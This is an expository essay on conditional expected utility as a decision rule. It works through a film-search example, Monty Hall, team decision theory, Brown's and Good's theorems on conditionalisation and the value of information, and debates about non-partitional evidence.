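# Conditional expected utility as a decision rule for agents with partial information

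## Decisions made with part of the information

The conditional expected utility of an action is its average value over the ways the world might be, with each weighted by its probability given what the agent has observed. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, includes the simple rule of taking the action with the highest conditional expected utility. A doctor roughly follows this rule when choosing a treatment based on a test result, as does a poker player who decides to call after watching an opponent raise. The rule needs an argument because an agent usually also wants to do well over all the situations it might have met, not only the one it did meet, and it is not obvious that following the rule case by case achieves this.

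The doubt grows when several people act for one purpose. John Wentworth's *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*, a series of essays on how to describe agents mathematically, contrasts a person with a company. A person is fairly centralised. About every tenth of a second, the brain receives new input from the eyes and ears, updates a single picture of the world, and moves the muscles based on that picture. (Wentworth concedes that this is not very accurate even for people.) A company has no such picture. A cashier sees and hears her customers while a marketing editor adjusts the wording of an advertisement, and most of what either knows never reaches the other. Each acts on local information, and the company's results depend on both.

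Wentworth's other, smaller example is a search for a film. Someone who wants to watch it that evening looks on Netflix, doesn't find it, asks a friend for a copy and then tries Amazon. If she went back to Netflix because she had forgotten her first search, that would be a mistake. If two friends search, she might look on Netflix while he goes through his parents' DVDs. He finds nothing and, having heard nothing from her, looks on Netflix too. They have searched the same place twice, but neither has made a mistake, because when messages are slow it may well be quicker to search separately. Wentworth still counts the pair as maximising a single expected utility, although each has only part of the information.

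### Worlds, observations and policies

The case of a single searcher is easier, and a numerical example can illustrate most of the definitions. Suppose that exactly one place has the film tonight: Netflix with probability 0.5, the public library with probability 0.3, or a shop in town with probability 0.2. She can check Netflix from home, and its listing is never wrong. The library and the shop publish no catalogue, and she has time for only one trip. Watching the film gives her a utility of 10. A trip to the shop reduces her utility by 2, whether or not she finds the film there, while streaming and going to the library don't reduce it.

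A *world*, written X, specifies everything relevant that the agent does not control. The searcher faces three worlds, N, L and S, one for each place the film could be. Each world has a probability P(X), and the probabilities sum to one. A world also specifies any chance event that affects what the agent observes. For example, if a patient takes a medical test that is sometimes wrong, each world specifies both whether the patient is ill and whether the test errs, so the doctor faces four worlds.

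Because the world X includes the outcomes of chance, an *observation* can be a function of it, o = f(X). Each world produces exactly one observation, but several worlds may produce the same one. For the searcher, f(N) is "listed", while f(L) and f(S) are both "not listed". Her decision can depend only on the observation, so she must act the same way in any two worlds that produce the same one. Once she has observed o, any world that would have produced a different observation is a *ruled-out world*.

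The *utility* u(a, X) is a number for how good the outcome is when the agent takes action a in world X. The searcher's utilities are these:

| World | Probability | What she observes | Stream | Go to the library | Go to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: on Netflix | 0.5 | listed | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| L: in the library | 0.3 | not listed | not possible | 10 | −2 |
| S: in the shop | 0.2 | not listed | not possible | 0 | 8 |

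A *policy*, written A, assigns an action A(o) to every observation o the agent might receive, like a lookup table with one row per observation. The searcher's table has two rows. She has three possible actions in the row "listed" and two in the row "not listed", which makes six policies. One of them is "stream it if it is there, otherwise go to the shop". Unlike an action, a policy includes an instruction for the observation she does not receive.

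The *prior expected utility* of a policy is its expected utility over all worlds, computed before any observation:

EU(A) = Σ_X P(X) · u(A(f(X)), X)

The expression reads best from the inside outwards. World X produces the observation f(X); the policy turns that observation into the action A(f(X)); the action, taken in world X, has some utility; and the sum adds up these utilities in proportion to the probabilities of the worlds. For the searcher the formula becomes

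EU(A) = 0.5 · u(A(listed), N) + 0.3 · u(A(not listed), L) + 0.2 · u(A(not listed), S)

and she could work it out for all six policies in the morning, long before she opens Netflix.

The *conditional expected utility* of an action a, for an agent that has observed o, is

E[u(a, X) | f(X) = o] = (1 / P(o)) · Σ_{X : f(X) = o} P(X) · u(a, X)

where P(o) is the total probability of the worlds that produce o. The sum leaves out every ruled-out world. The division by P(o), known as *normalisation*, rescales the probabilities of the remaining worlds so that they again sum to one.

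For a company or a pair of friends the same notation needs only an index. Decision i receives the observation o_i = f_i(X), follows the policy A_i and so takes the action A_i(o_i). The functions f_i may all differ, since the cashier and the editor look at different parts of one world. There is still a single utility, u(A, X), where A now stands for the whole collection of policies, and its value can depend on all the actions together: a price cut that nobody advertises may earn less than either the old price or a well-advertised new one. The prior expected utility of the collection is

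EU(A) = Σ_X P(X) · u(A_1(f_1(X)), …, A_n(f_n(X)), X)

Prior expected utility is defined for a whole policy, or a whole set of policies, and averages over every world, while conditional expected utility is defined for one action at one moment and averages over only the worlds that the agent's observation hasn't ruled out. If an agent judges policies by prior expected utility, should each of its decisions maximise conditional expected utility given its own observation?

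In the searcher's case, the question is whether two procedures can lead to different actions. She can compare six policies in the morning and follow the best one, or she can make no plan, open Netflix in the evening and compare the actions open to her then. If the procedures could lead to different actions, she would sometimes have a reason in the evening to abandon the morning's plan, even though nothing had happened that the plan had not allowed for. She would then need a further principle to decide which procedure to trust.

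Textbooks generally present conditioning as a rule about belief, under which an agent that learns o replaces each P(X) with the probability of X given o. If the answer to the question is yes, conditioning also follows from planning well. An agent that never revised its beliefs, and only looked up the right row of a well-made table, would then act just like one that revised its beliefs and deliberated.

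### Conditional on an observation or on an act

The phrase "conditional expected utility" has a second use in philosophy, and the two are easy to confuse because both put a bar inside the brackets. In the definition above, the agent conditions on what it has observed. In the decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the agent conditions on the act it is considering:

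V(a) = Σ_X P(X | a) · u(a, X)

Jeffrey's agent treats its own act as news and judges the act by how good the world would probably be if that news were true. This can matter a great deal when an act is a symptom of something it does not cause.

The usual example comes from a conjecture by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a gene which causes cancer also gives people a taste for cigarettes. One person in five carries the gene, including half of all smokers and a tenth of non-smokers. All carriers get cancer, and no one else does. Cancer lowers utility by 100, and the pleasure of smoking adds 1. A man who knows nothing about his own genes is deciding whether to smoke. If he conditions on the act, the expected utility of smoking is 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49 and that of abstaining is −0.1 × 100 = −10, so he abstains. If he conditions only on what he has observed,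 which is nothing, his probability of carrying the gene is 0.2 whether or not he smokes. The expected utility of smoking is then 1 − 20 = −19 and that of abstaining is −20, so he smokes.

Philosophers call the first method evidential decision theory. The second gives the answer of its rival, causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes. Decision theorists would like a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising the theory's version of expected utility. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, observes that the evidential theory can rest on such a theorem, proved by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, and says that the causal theory's main foundational weakness is the lack of an adequate counterpart.

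The dispute makes no difference in a large class of problems, because the two senses often give the same number. They agree whenever the act adds no information about the world to what the observation supplies, that is, whenever P(X | a, o) = P(X | o) for every world X. The film search is one of these problems. Deciding to walk to the library is no evidence that the library has the film, so the searcher gets the same answer whether or not she conditions on the act. From here on, "conditional" means conditional on an observation, and the act enters only through the utility.

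### Savage, the theory of teams, and Wentworth

The framework of worlds and policies goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he defined an act as a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world, and proved that a person whose preferences among acts obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. A policy is an act in Savage's sense, because once the searcher has filled in both rows of her table, each world has a definite result. One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, comes close to the rule about observations. Under this principle, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, a preference between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are.

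Savage studied decisions by one person. The economist Jacob Marschak extended the subject to groups in a 1955 paper, and he and Roy Radner developed this work into what they called the economic theory of teams. Radner published the central mathematical paper, "Team Decision Problems", in 1962, and their joint book followed in 1972. In a dictionary entry, Radner (2018) defines a team as a number of decision makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decision variables and may base their decisions on different information. He places the theory between the study of individual choice and game theory. As in a game, each member must consider what the others will do. But no member has a motive to deceive or exploit another, so any remaining difficulty comes from how information is distributed among them.

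Radner divides the theory into two problems: how to allocate decisions and information among the members, and which decision rules are efficient given that allocation. The question about conditional expected utility belongs to the second problem, with the information structure taken as fixed. Early applications included Martin Beckmann's 1958 work on airline reservations as a team problem and C. B. McGuire's 1961 work on team models of a sales organisation. Airline reservations are a good example of a team problem because clerks in different offices sell seats on the same aircraft without seeing each other's latest bookings.

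Wentworth came to the same structure by asking what makes something an agent. He began by arguing, in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), that a system which steers part of the world into a narrow range of states can be described as maximising an expected utility. His proof about separate decisions appeared on 25 April 2022 as *[Request for Distillation] Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning*. *Call For Distillers*, published earlier that month, had asked for people who could turn other researchers' mathematics into readable prose. As an experiment, Wentworth posted the argument without examples or motivation, hoping that someone would supply them. One reader offered 500 dollars for the work.

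The essay with the cashier and the marketing editor builds on two essays from May 2022. *Against Time in Agent Models* (13 May) criticised the habit of modelling an agent as one central state that changes at each tick of a clock. *Optimization at a Distance* (16 May) proposed that agents are interesting to the extent that they influence things far from themselves, as when someone acts now to plan a party that is still some way off. The later essay adds that the actions may be far from one another as well as from their target.

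Marschak and Radner were clearly the first to work out the mathematics of shared utility and divided information, and Radner's 1962 paper already used the condition that each member's action be best given that member's own information. Wentworth's version is shorter and makes fewer starting assumptions. He begins with a system whose goal is to do well in many possible worlds, and which will not pass up an improvement in one world that makes none of the others worse, rather than with probabilities. Conditional expected utility then follows in a few lines of algebra, which depend on how many terms of the prior expected utility change when the agent alters a single row of its lookup table.

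## How worlds ruled out by an observation drop out of the choice

Suppose the searcher has filled in her table with "stream it if it is there, otherwise go to the library", and wonders whether to change "library" to "shop". The change makes no difference in world N, where Netflix lists the film and she streams it under either plan. N adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the prior expected utility of both plans. The plans' utilities can differ only in L and S, so she can choose between them by considering those two worlds alone. The same reasoning works for any number of worlds, observations and actions.

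### The derivation for one decision

The prior expected utility of a policy A has one term for each world. Grouping the worlds by observation puts each of them in exactly one group, so adding the terms group by group leaves the total unchanged:

EU(A) = Σ_X P(X) · u(A(f(X)), X) = Σ_o Σ_{X : f(X) = o} P(X) · u(A(o), X)

Within a group f(X) is always o, so A(f(X)) has become A(o). Now take one particular observation, o*, and write its group separately from all the others:

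EU(A) = Σ_{X : f(X) = o*} P(X) · u(A(o*), X) + Σ_{X : f(X) ≠ o*} P(X) · u(A(f(X)), X)

The action A(o*) occurs only before the plus sign. Everything after the plus sign depends on other rows of the table and stays the same whatever the agent enters in row o*. The best entry is therefore the action a with the largest value of

Σ_{X : f(X) = o*} P(X) · u(a, X)

and this sum contains no ruled-out world. It equals the conditional expected utility of a multiplied by P(o*), a positive number that is the same for every action, so the action with the largest sum also has the highest conditional expected utility.

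The agent can treat every row this way. No row's sum depends on another row's action, so she can fill in the rows separately, and the finished table will have the highest prior expected utility of all policies. With ten observations and three actions, she calculates thirty sums instead of comparing 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies.

For the film search, each figure below is a utility multiplied by the probability of its world:

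| Plan | From N | From L | From S | All worlds | L and S alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream, otherwise library | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Stream, otherwise shop | 5 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 6 | 1 |

The library wins by 2 either way. If streaming the film were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the totals would be 503 and 501, and the library would still win by 2. (The other four policies do something other than stream when Netflix has the film, which costs them at least 5.)

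World N drops out because nothing she writes in the row "not listed" affects what happens in N, not because she has stopped believing in it. She can do the whole calculation in the morning, when N is still the most likely of the three worlds, and she leaves it out then for the same reason as in the evening.

### Older forms of the result

Savage assumed what this derivation proves. The library plan and the shop plan have the same consequence in N, so under his sure-thing principle her preference between them should not depend on what that consequence is. His example was a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. If he would buy knowing that the Republican will win, and would also buy knowing that the Democrat will win, he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage derived expected utility from this principle and other axioms. The derivation above assumes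 expected utility, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts the principle. Some people's preferences do violate it, as "Preferences that cannot be summed world by world" explains.

Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, turned the result into an argument about how to revise beliefs. Imagine an agent who knows that she will soon learn which member of a partition is true, a partition being a set of propositions of which exactly one must hold. She has to choose now how she will revise her probabilities in each case. After learning which one is true, she will face a decision and take the action with the highest expected utility by her revised probabilities. Brown showed that, judged by her current probabilities, no method of revision has higher expected utility than conditionalisation, which means conditioning her beliefs on what she has learned. For some decisions, any other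 method has lower expected utility.

Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, sets out the proof, which reverses the algebra above. For each thing she might learn, the action she picks after conditioning has at least as high a conditional expected utility as the action she would pick under a rival method. Multiplying both expected utilities by the probability of learning that thing turns them into sums weighted by her original probabilities. Adding these up over everything she might learn gives each method's prior expected utility, and conditioning's is at least as high as the rival's. Pettigrew lets the available actions vary with what she learns, which the film search requires because she can't stream a film that Netflix doesn't have.

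After "not listed", conditioning gives the searcher probabilities of 0.6 for the library and 0.4 for the shop. Suppose she overreacts and puts them at 0.3 and 0.7. The library trip then looks worth 3 and the shop trip 5, so she goes to the shop, and the morning value of revising her opinions this way is 6 instead of 8. If she makes a smaller error and puts both at 0.5, she still goes to the library and loses nothing. Her choice changes only when the library's probability falls below 0.4. A mistaken revision does harm only when it changes the choice, which is why Brown's inequality is strict for some decisions and not for all.

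Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, credits the argument to Savage and the statistician I. J. Good as well as to Brown, and notes that it supports only a plan to conditionalize. To conclude that the agent must actually revise her beliefs this way, one might add three premises: that she always knows a partition from which her evidence will come, that rationality requires her to plan for each member of it, and that she must then carry out the plan. Philosophers have denied all three, and Pettigrew himself denies the last. The same gap exists in the film search. If in the evening the searcher still weighs L against S at three to two, she will do what her morning table recommends. The algebra shows that the table depends on those weights, but not that she would be irrational to have changed her mind about them since the morning.

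A policy, as defined here, gives one action for each observation. Pettigrew asks what happens if a rule for updating beliefs can permit more than one response to the same observation. A meteorologist thinks a hurricane has a 60% chance of hitting Panama City, 20% of hitting Pensacola, and 20% of hitting one of two towns outside Florida. A friend tells her that it has landed in Florida. Conditioning puts Panama City at 75%, but her rule permits her to settle on either 70% or 80%. If one values such a rule by averaging over the responses it permits, conditioning does at least as well in every decision and better in some. But because 75 is the average of 70 and 80, she can also be described as treating the fact that she settled on 80% as further evidence about the hurricane. In that case she is conditioning on a more detailed observation than "it landed in Florida", and Brown's argument does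 not count against her.

Brown's proof doesn't require the utility to come from actions. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) explains that Hilary Greaves and David Wallace adapted the proof in 2006 by replacing the utility of actions with the accuracy of the agent's probabilities, roughly how close they are to the truth. They needed one extra premise, that any set of probabilities has a higher expected accuracy than every other set when the expectation is calculated using that set. Conditioning then has the highest expected accuracy.

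Statisticians state the result in terms of losses. A statistician observes data x and has to make a decision, such as an estimate of an unknown quantity θ. A loss function gives the penalty for each decision at each value of θ, and a decision rule assigns a decision to every possible x. In the vocabulary used here, a world is a pair of θ and x, the data are the observation, and the decision rule is the policy. The lecture notes *Statistical Decision Theory* prove that whoever minimises the expected loss given x, for each x separately, also minimises the expected loss over θ and x together, which statisticians call the Bayes risk. The joint density of θ and x factors into the density of θ given x and the density of x, so

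E[L(θ, δ(X))] = ∫ E[L(θ, δ(x)) | X = x] · f(x) dx

where δ is the decision rule, L is the loss and f(x) is here the density of the data. Since f(x) is never negative, making the inner expectation as small as possible at every x makes the whole integral as small as possible. The notes call this "astounding", because it replaces a search through all functions from data to decisions with an ordinary minimisation at the one x that turned up. If the loss is the squared error, for instance, the best estimate is the average value of θ given the data, and the statistician can find it without considering what she would have estimated from other data.

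### What the derivation assumes

The algebra is short because the set-up makes the following assumptions, each of which fails in some ordinary or at least imaginable case.

| Assumption | A case where it fails | Section |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a policy is a sum over worlds, weighted by probability | Someone judges a policy by its worst possible result | "Preferences that cannot be summed world by world" |
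| The agent can fill in each row freely, whatever stands in the others | A hospital has beds for one in twenty of the patients it tests, so admitting people with one test result leaves less room for people with another | "Dividing by the probability of the observation" |
| An action has no effect in ruled-out worlds | Somebody predicts what the agent would do on seeing o, and acts on the prediction in worlds where the agent sees something else | "Actions that affect worlds the observation has ruled out" |
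| The action does not alter the observation | A manager's decision changes the sales figures that a colleague will see | "Actions that change what other decision makers observe" |
| The decision occurs once in each world | A driver who forgets earlier junctions reaches two identical ones on the same trip | "The same decision occurring more than once in one world" |

The expression u(A(f(X)), X) already contains the assumptions about ruled-out worlds, unaltered observations and single occurrence. In any world X, utility depends on only one entry of the table, f(X) fixes the row before the agent chooses, and the entry is used once. If a predictor responded to the entry for o* in worlds where the agent sees something else, A(o*) would appear in both terms of the sum, and the agent could no longer treat the second term, which covers those worlds, as a constant.

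### The input and the proposition it states

The derivation sorts worlds by the observation they produce, which is easy to confuse with sorting them by whether what the agent has learned is true in them.

The Monty Hall puzzle shows the difference. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A game show contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to door 2. She has learned that the car is not behind door 3. If she keeps every location consistent with that fact, doors 1 and 2 remain, with probability 1/2 each, and switching gains her nothing.

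What she received, however, was the sight of the host opening door 3. For this to be a function of the world, a world must specify what the host does as well as where the car is. Suppose he always opens a door that hides a goat and that she did not pick, and that he chooses at random when he has two such doors. Let the car be worth 1:

| World | Probability | What she sees | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
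| Car behind 1, host opens 2 | 1/6 | door 2 open | 1 | 0 |
| Car behind 1, host opens 3 | 1/6 | door 3 open | 1 | 0 |
| Car behind 2, host opens 3 | 1/3 | door 3 open | 0 | 1 |
| Car behind 3, host opens 2 | 1/3 | door 2 open | 0 | 1 |

Two worlds produce the observation "door 3 open". Over these, staying scores 1/6 and switching scores 1/3. Dividing each by their sum, 1/2, gives a probability of 1/3 that the car is behind door 1 and 2/3 that it is behind door 2. Prior expected utility gives the same result, since a contestant wins a third of the time by always staying and two thirds of the time by always switching.

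The table also shows the error in the other calculation, which conditions on the proposition that the car is not behind door 3. That proposition is true in the world where the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 2, so the calculation keeps this world. But the contestant would have seen door 2 open in that world, not door 3, so her observation rules it out. Including its probability of 1/6 makes staying and switching look equally good. This mistake can change her choice. If switching cost her a tenth of the car's value, the mistaken calculation would favour staying, by 0.5 to 0.4, even though over all four worlds always staying is worth about 0.33 and always switching about 0.57.

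### When the simpler conditioning is safe

Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, call the three possible locations of the car the naive space. The sophisticated space also describes what the host would do in each case. They ask when conditioning in the naive space gives the right answer, and the test they use comes from the statistics of missing data, where its name is "coarsening at random". Suppose the agent might learn that the world lies in some set U. Conditioning on U is correct if she was equally likely to receive this message in every world in U:

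P(message U | w) = P(message U | w′) for all w and w′ in U

Monty Hall fails the test because the host is certain to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, but opens it only half the time when the car is behind door 1. Changing that probability would not make the naive answer right for both of the doors he might open. If he opens door 3 with probability q when the car is behind door 1, then after she sees door 3 open, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q), which equals the naive answer of 1/2 only if q = 1. But if q = 1 and he opens door 2, she can be sure that the car is behind door 3, while the naive calculation still gives that a probability of 1/2.

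The trouble arises because the two messages overlap. "Not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" are both true when the car is behind door 1, so the host can choose which to convey. Grünwald and Halpern prove that naive conditioning is safe whatever the probabilities only if no two possible messages can be true together. With two overlapping messages, it cannot be right for both unless the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. With three messages, if exactly two are always true and each pair is possible, naive conditioning works provided that the speaker chooses between the two true ones with equal probability. Naive conditioning is also safe when someone picks a measuring instrument without regard to the state of the world and then reports its reading, a situation statisticians often meet. A simple example is a survey in which some answers are missing purely by chance.

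The film search meets the condition for the simplest reason, which is that "listed" and "not listed" exclude each other. The searcher therefore needed only three worlds and didn't have to model how Netflix decides what to display.

*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) likewise attributes the error to the choice of sample space, not to conditioning. In one of its examples, someone rolls a fair die and announces either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", choosing at random when both are true. If the announcement is "1, 2, 3 or 4", naive conditioning gives a probability of 1/2 that the roll was a 3 or a 4. The correct probability is 1/3, because a roll of 3 or 4 leads to the other announcement half the time.

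Grünwald and Halpern give practical reasons for using the naive space. A computer tracking which of 100 people have a disease already has to handle 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, before it accounts for who reports what, or why. Often nobody knows the probabilities that the larger space requires, and sometimes nobody can even list its members. In the Judy Benjamin problem, which they take from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a lost soldier hears over the radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in the headquarters area. Then the radio fails. To condition correctly, she would need to know everything headquarters might have said, and when.

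An agent can sometimes make a decision without knowing every probability. If the host opens door 3, the contestant's chance of winning by switching is 1/(1 + q), where q is the probability that he opens door 3 when both unchosen doors hide goats. This chance is at least 1/2 for any host who follows the rules, so she can switch without knowing how he chooses between goats.

### Information that does not partition the worlds

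Conditioning on "I received o" always works in this respect because an observation function puts every world in exactly one group. The sets of worlds that people consider possible need not form separate groups like this. Geanakoplos (1989) studied agents who take their information at face value in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*. Suppose that a decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays, and that scientists who detected them would investigate and discover the decay. If the layer is sound, there are no rays, but the scientists do not notice the absence of something they never thought to look for, so they remain in doubt. They consider only one world possible when the layer is decaying, but both when it is sound. Sherlock Holmes, whose remark about the dog that did nothing in the night-time opens the paper, would have inferred from the absence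 of rays that the layer was sound.

Agents like this can do worse with information than without it. Another of Geanakoplos's examples has three worlds, a, b and c, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A bet wins 1 if the world is b and loses 1 otherwise. The agent considers a and b possible when the world is a, and b and c possible when it is c. When the world is b, she knows that it is b.

| True world | Worlds she considers possible | Sum for betting | What she does |
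|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, b | −2/7 + 3/7 = 1/7 | bets |
| b | b | 3/7 | bets |
| c | b, c | 3/7 − 2/7 = 1/7 | bets |

She maximises expected utility over the worlds she considers possible, so she bets every time. But always betting has a prior expected utility of −2/7 + 3/7 − 2/7 = −1/7. With no information, she would have declined and scored 0.

Her mistake violates the regrouping step of the derivation, which puts each world in exactly one group. World b appears in all three rows, so she uses its favourable 3/7 three times, although a bet she makes in a or c can't win anything in b. If she asked in which worlds she would be considering exactly these possibilities, she would find only one each time. She would then know the true world, bet only in b, and have a prior expected utility of 3/7.

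Geanakoplos gives three conditions under which an agent's information never leaves her worse off than a coarser partition would. First, she always considers the true world possible. Second, if she knows something, she would also know it in every world she considers possible. Third, any two sets of worlds that she might consider possible either have no member in common or lie one inside the other. If any condition fails, there is some decision in which she would do better with less information. The bettor fails the third condition, because {a, b} and {b, c} overlap without either containing the other. The ozone scientists satisfy all three, so their inattention never makes them worse off than ignorance would, although Holmes would still do better than they do.

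### Agents who are unsure what their evidence is

Geanakoplos treats overlapping information as an error in processing, but some philosophers think a perfectly rational agent could also have it. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, points out that the theorem of Greaves and Wallace assumes that the propositions the agent might learn form a partition and that the agent is certain that whatever she learns is true. It is hard to see why rationality should guarantee the partition, since an agent may think that the strongest proposition she learns could be either P or the conjunction of P and Q, and these are not mutually exclusive.

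Schoenfield proves that, without the assumptions, an agent who learns P maximises expected accuracy by conditioning on the proposition that she has learned P. The contestant had to do this when she conditioned on the host's opening of door 3. When both assumptions hold, this rule gives the same result as conditioning on P itself. *Accurate Updating* credits Matthias Hild with introducing it in 1998 under the name "auto-epistemic conditionalization".

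The rule makes the agent certain of what she has learned, a consequence that many philosophers resist. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, calls those who accept it internalists. Externalists hold that someone can have a body of evidence without having evidence that it is all the evidence they have. One of their examples, from Timothy Williamson, is a brief glimpse of a distant clock with no markings. The viewer learns only that the hand lies within some interval. Had the hand been slightly further on, she might have learned that it lay within a slightly different, overlapping interval. If she knew exactly which interval her evidence supported, she could use that to narrow down the hand's position more than her eyesight supposedly allows.

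Gallow compares the two views in a game with three cups and a ball. While the cups are moving, a player tries to peek under the nearest one. She might find the ball under a particular cup, find a particular cup empty, or see nothing, which makes seven possible pieces of evidence about the ball. Some of them overlap, such as "not under cup 1" and "not under cup 2". The internalist replies that she also learns how her own opinions have changed, and since each of the seven would change them differently, the possibilities for her full evidence form a partition. Suppose instead that she lacks this introspective evidence, that all seven changes were equally likely beforehand, and that she conditions only on cup 1 being empty. She correctly gives each of the other cups a probability of 1/2, but gives a probability of only 6/28, or about 0.21, to her opinions having changed in the way they just did.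 Gallow admits that most externalists would grant her some knowledge of her own mind in a case this simple and look for ignorance in more complicated ones.

Bernhard Salow raises a stronger objection to conditioning on overlapping evidence. An externalist who does this could deliberately delude herself by designing experiments certain to raise her confidence in a claim, whether or not it is true. The bettor in the three-world example is in this situation. Her probability for b starts at 3/7 and rises to 1 in world b and to 3/5 in a and c, so every possible outcome makes her more confident of b. Gallow concludes that externalists should give up conditionalisation, and proposes instead the rule with the highest expected accuracy among those they should regard as available. This rule agrees with conditioning whenever the evidence settles what the evidence is.

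Others are less willing to accept this consequence. In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) writes that externalists seem forced either to accept the main arguments for conditionalisation and abandon externalism, or to reject those arguments and lose some of the best reasons for conditioning at all. He argues that the conflict can be resolved. Philosophers also disagree about what kind of agent the examples describe. Gallow and others assume that in any such case the agent has evidence that she does not respond rationally to her evidence. In *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, Schwarz finds this connection puzzling at first sight but concludes that the assumption makes sense. If Schwarz is right, the dispute is partly about how an agent should allow for her own failings.

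Much of this matters less for choosing a policy than for the theory of belief. An observation here is whatever the decision can depend on. If a red wall in white light and a white wall in red light affect an agent's eyes in exactly the same way, no policy can treat them differently, so both worlds belong in the sum, even if a philosopher would say that her evidence is better when the wall really is red. If two worlds do affect her differently, a policy can assign them different actions, whether or not she could describe the difference. An engineer programming a thermostat can work out what it should do when its sensor reads 19 degrees by considering every world in which the sensor would read 19, including those in which the sensor is wrong. This method doesn't require the thermostat to have any beliefs about its reading.

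## Dividing by the probability of the observation

After Netflix fails to list the film, the undivided sums over the remaining worlds are 3 for the library and 1 for the shop. Dividing them by P(o) = 0.5, the probability of "not listed", gives conditional expected utilities of 6 and 2. The library's lead grows from 2 to 4, but the ranking doesn't change, because P(o) is positive and the same for both actions. Wentworth, in *Distributed Decisions*, therefore describes this normalisation as something one can do "for free".

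The two quantities are easy to mix up. A distillation of Wentworth's proof opens with a hand of poker and gives a formula for the player's expected winnings if her opponent raises. The formula adds up P(X) times the winnings over the worlds in which he raises, and never divides. Suppose he raises a quarter of the time, and calling then wins her 40 dollars on average. The formula gives 10 dollars. She still makes the right choice, because the formula divides the value of every alternative by four as well, but 10 dollars is the wrong answer to the question of how much she can expect to win once he has raised. (The later algebra in the distillation includes the factor correctly.)

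Programs that solve poker often use undivided sums on purpose. In counterfactual regret minimisation, a program plays against itself repeatedly and adjusts its strategy after each round. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) defines the "counterfactual value" of a situation as its conditional expected utility times the probability that chance and the opponent's play lead to it. The definition leaves out the probability that the player's own choices lead there. This makes the values awkward to learn from sampled hands, because how often those hands reach a situation depends on both players. The paper describes this as an obstacle to using the method in large games.

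### The value of information

Within one row of a policy, P(o) is the same for every action. It differs between rows, so anyone who adds values from several rows has to include it. The searcher must do this to know whether checking Netflix is worth the trouble.

Suppose that without checking she would have to commit herself to one place for the evening. If she relied on Netflix and the film wasn't there, she would watch nothing and get 0. The undivided sums are:

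| Choice | Listed | Not listed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on Netflix | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Go to the library | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Go to the shop | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best in each column | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Without the check, she has to take a whole row, and the best row is worth 5. With it, she can take the best entry in each column, for a total of 8. The check is worth 3, and she should make it unless she loses more than that by doing so.

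She can reach the same total from the conditional expected utilities, which are 10 after "listed" and 6 after "not listed". Weighting each by 0.5 gives 8. But if she mistook the undivided 5 and 3 for conditional expected utilities and weighted them by 0.5 again, she would get 4. That is less than the expected utility of 5 from not looking, so she would conclude that she was better off not looking.

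Free information can never have a negative value in a problem like this one. Write S(a, o) for the undivided sum of action a after observation o. Then

with the observation: Σ_o P(o) · max_a E[u(a, X) | f(X) = o] = Σ_o max_a S(a, o)

without it: max_a Σ_o S(a, o)

Let a₀ be the best action for an agent that makes no observation. For each o, the best action after seeing o scores at least S(a₀, o). Adding these inequalities over all observations shows that the first line is at least as large as the second. The two are equal only if a single action is best after every observation that has positive probability, in which case observing couldn't change what the agent does.

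I. J. Good published this proof in 1967, in a three-page note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the problem that prompted it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride him, and another relative to a longer list of facts. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both figures are correct, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good answered that she can expect to do better by using it. His proof justified gathering new evidence, whereas Ayer asked about evidence the bettor already had, but Good argued that consulting one's own records is also an observation and usually takes almost no effort.

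The result was older than Good's note. Frank Ramsey had proved a version in two manuscript pages that stayed unpublished, and Savage included one in his 1954 book. Torsell also names the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who gave a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931. In one of her examples, a card lies face down. Someone who knows only that it came from a full pack should assign a probability of 3/13 to its being a jack, queen or king. Seeing a mark on its back that only some of the cards have may change that probability to 1/5.

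Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* explains the theorem with a graph, which can also be drawn for the film. Let p be the probability of "not listed", with the odds between library and shop still three to two. Relying on Netflix is worth 10(1 − p) and going to the library is worth 6p. Without the check, her expected utility is the larger of these, and with it, her expected utility is their sum, so the check is worth the smaller of the two. Its value is 0 when p is 0 or 1, because she already knows whether Netflix lists the film. It is highest, at 3.75, when p = 0.625, where she would otherwise be indifferent between Netflix and the library.

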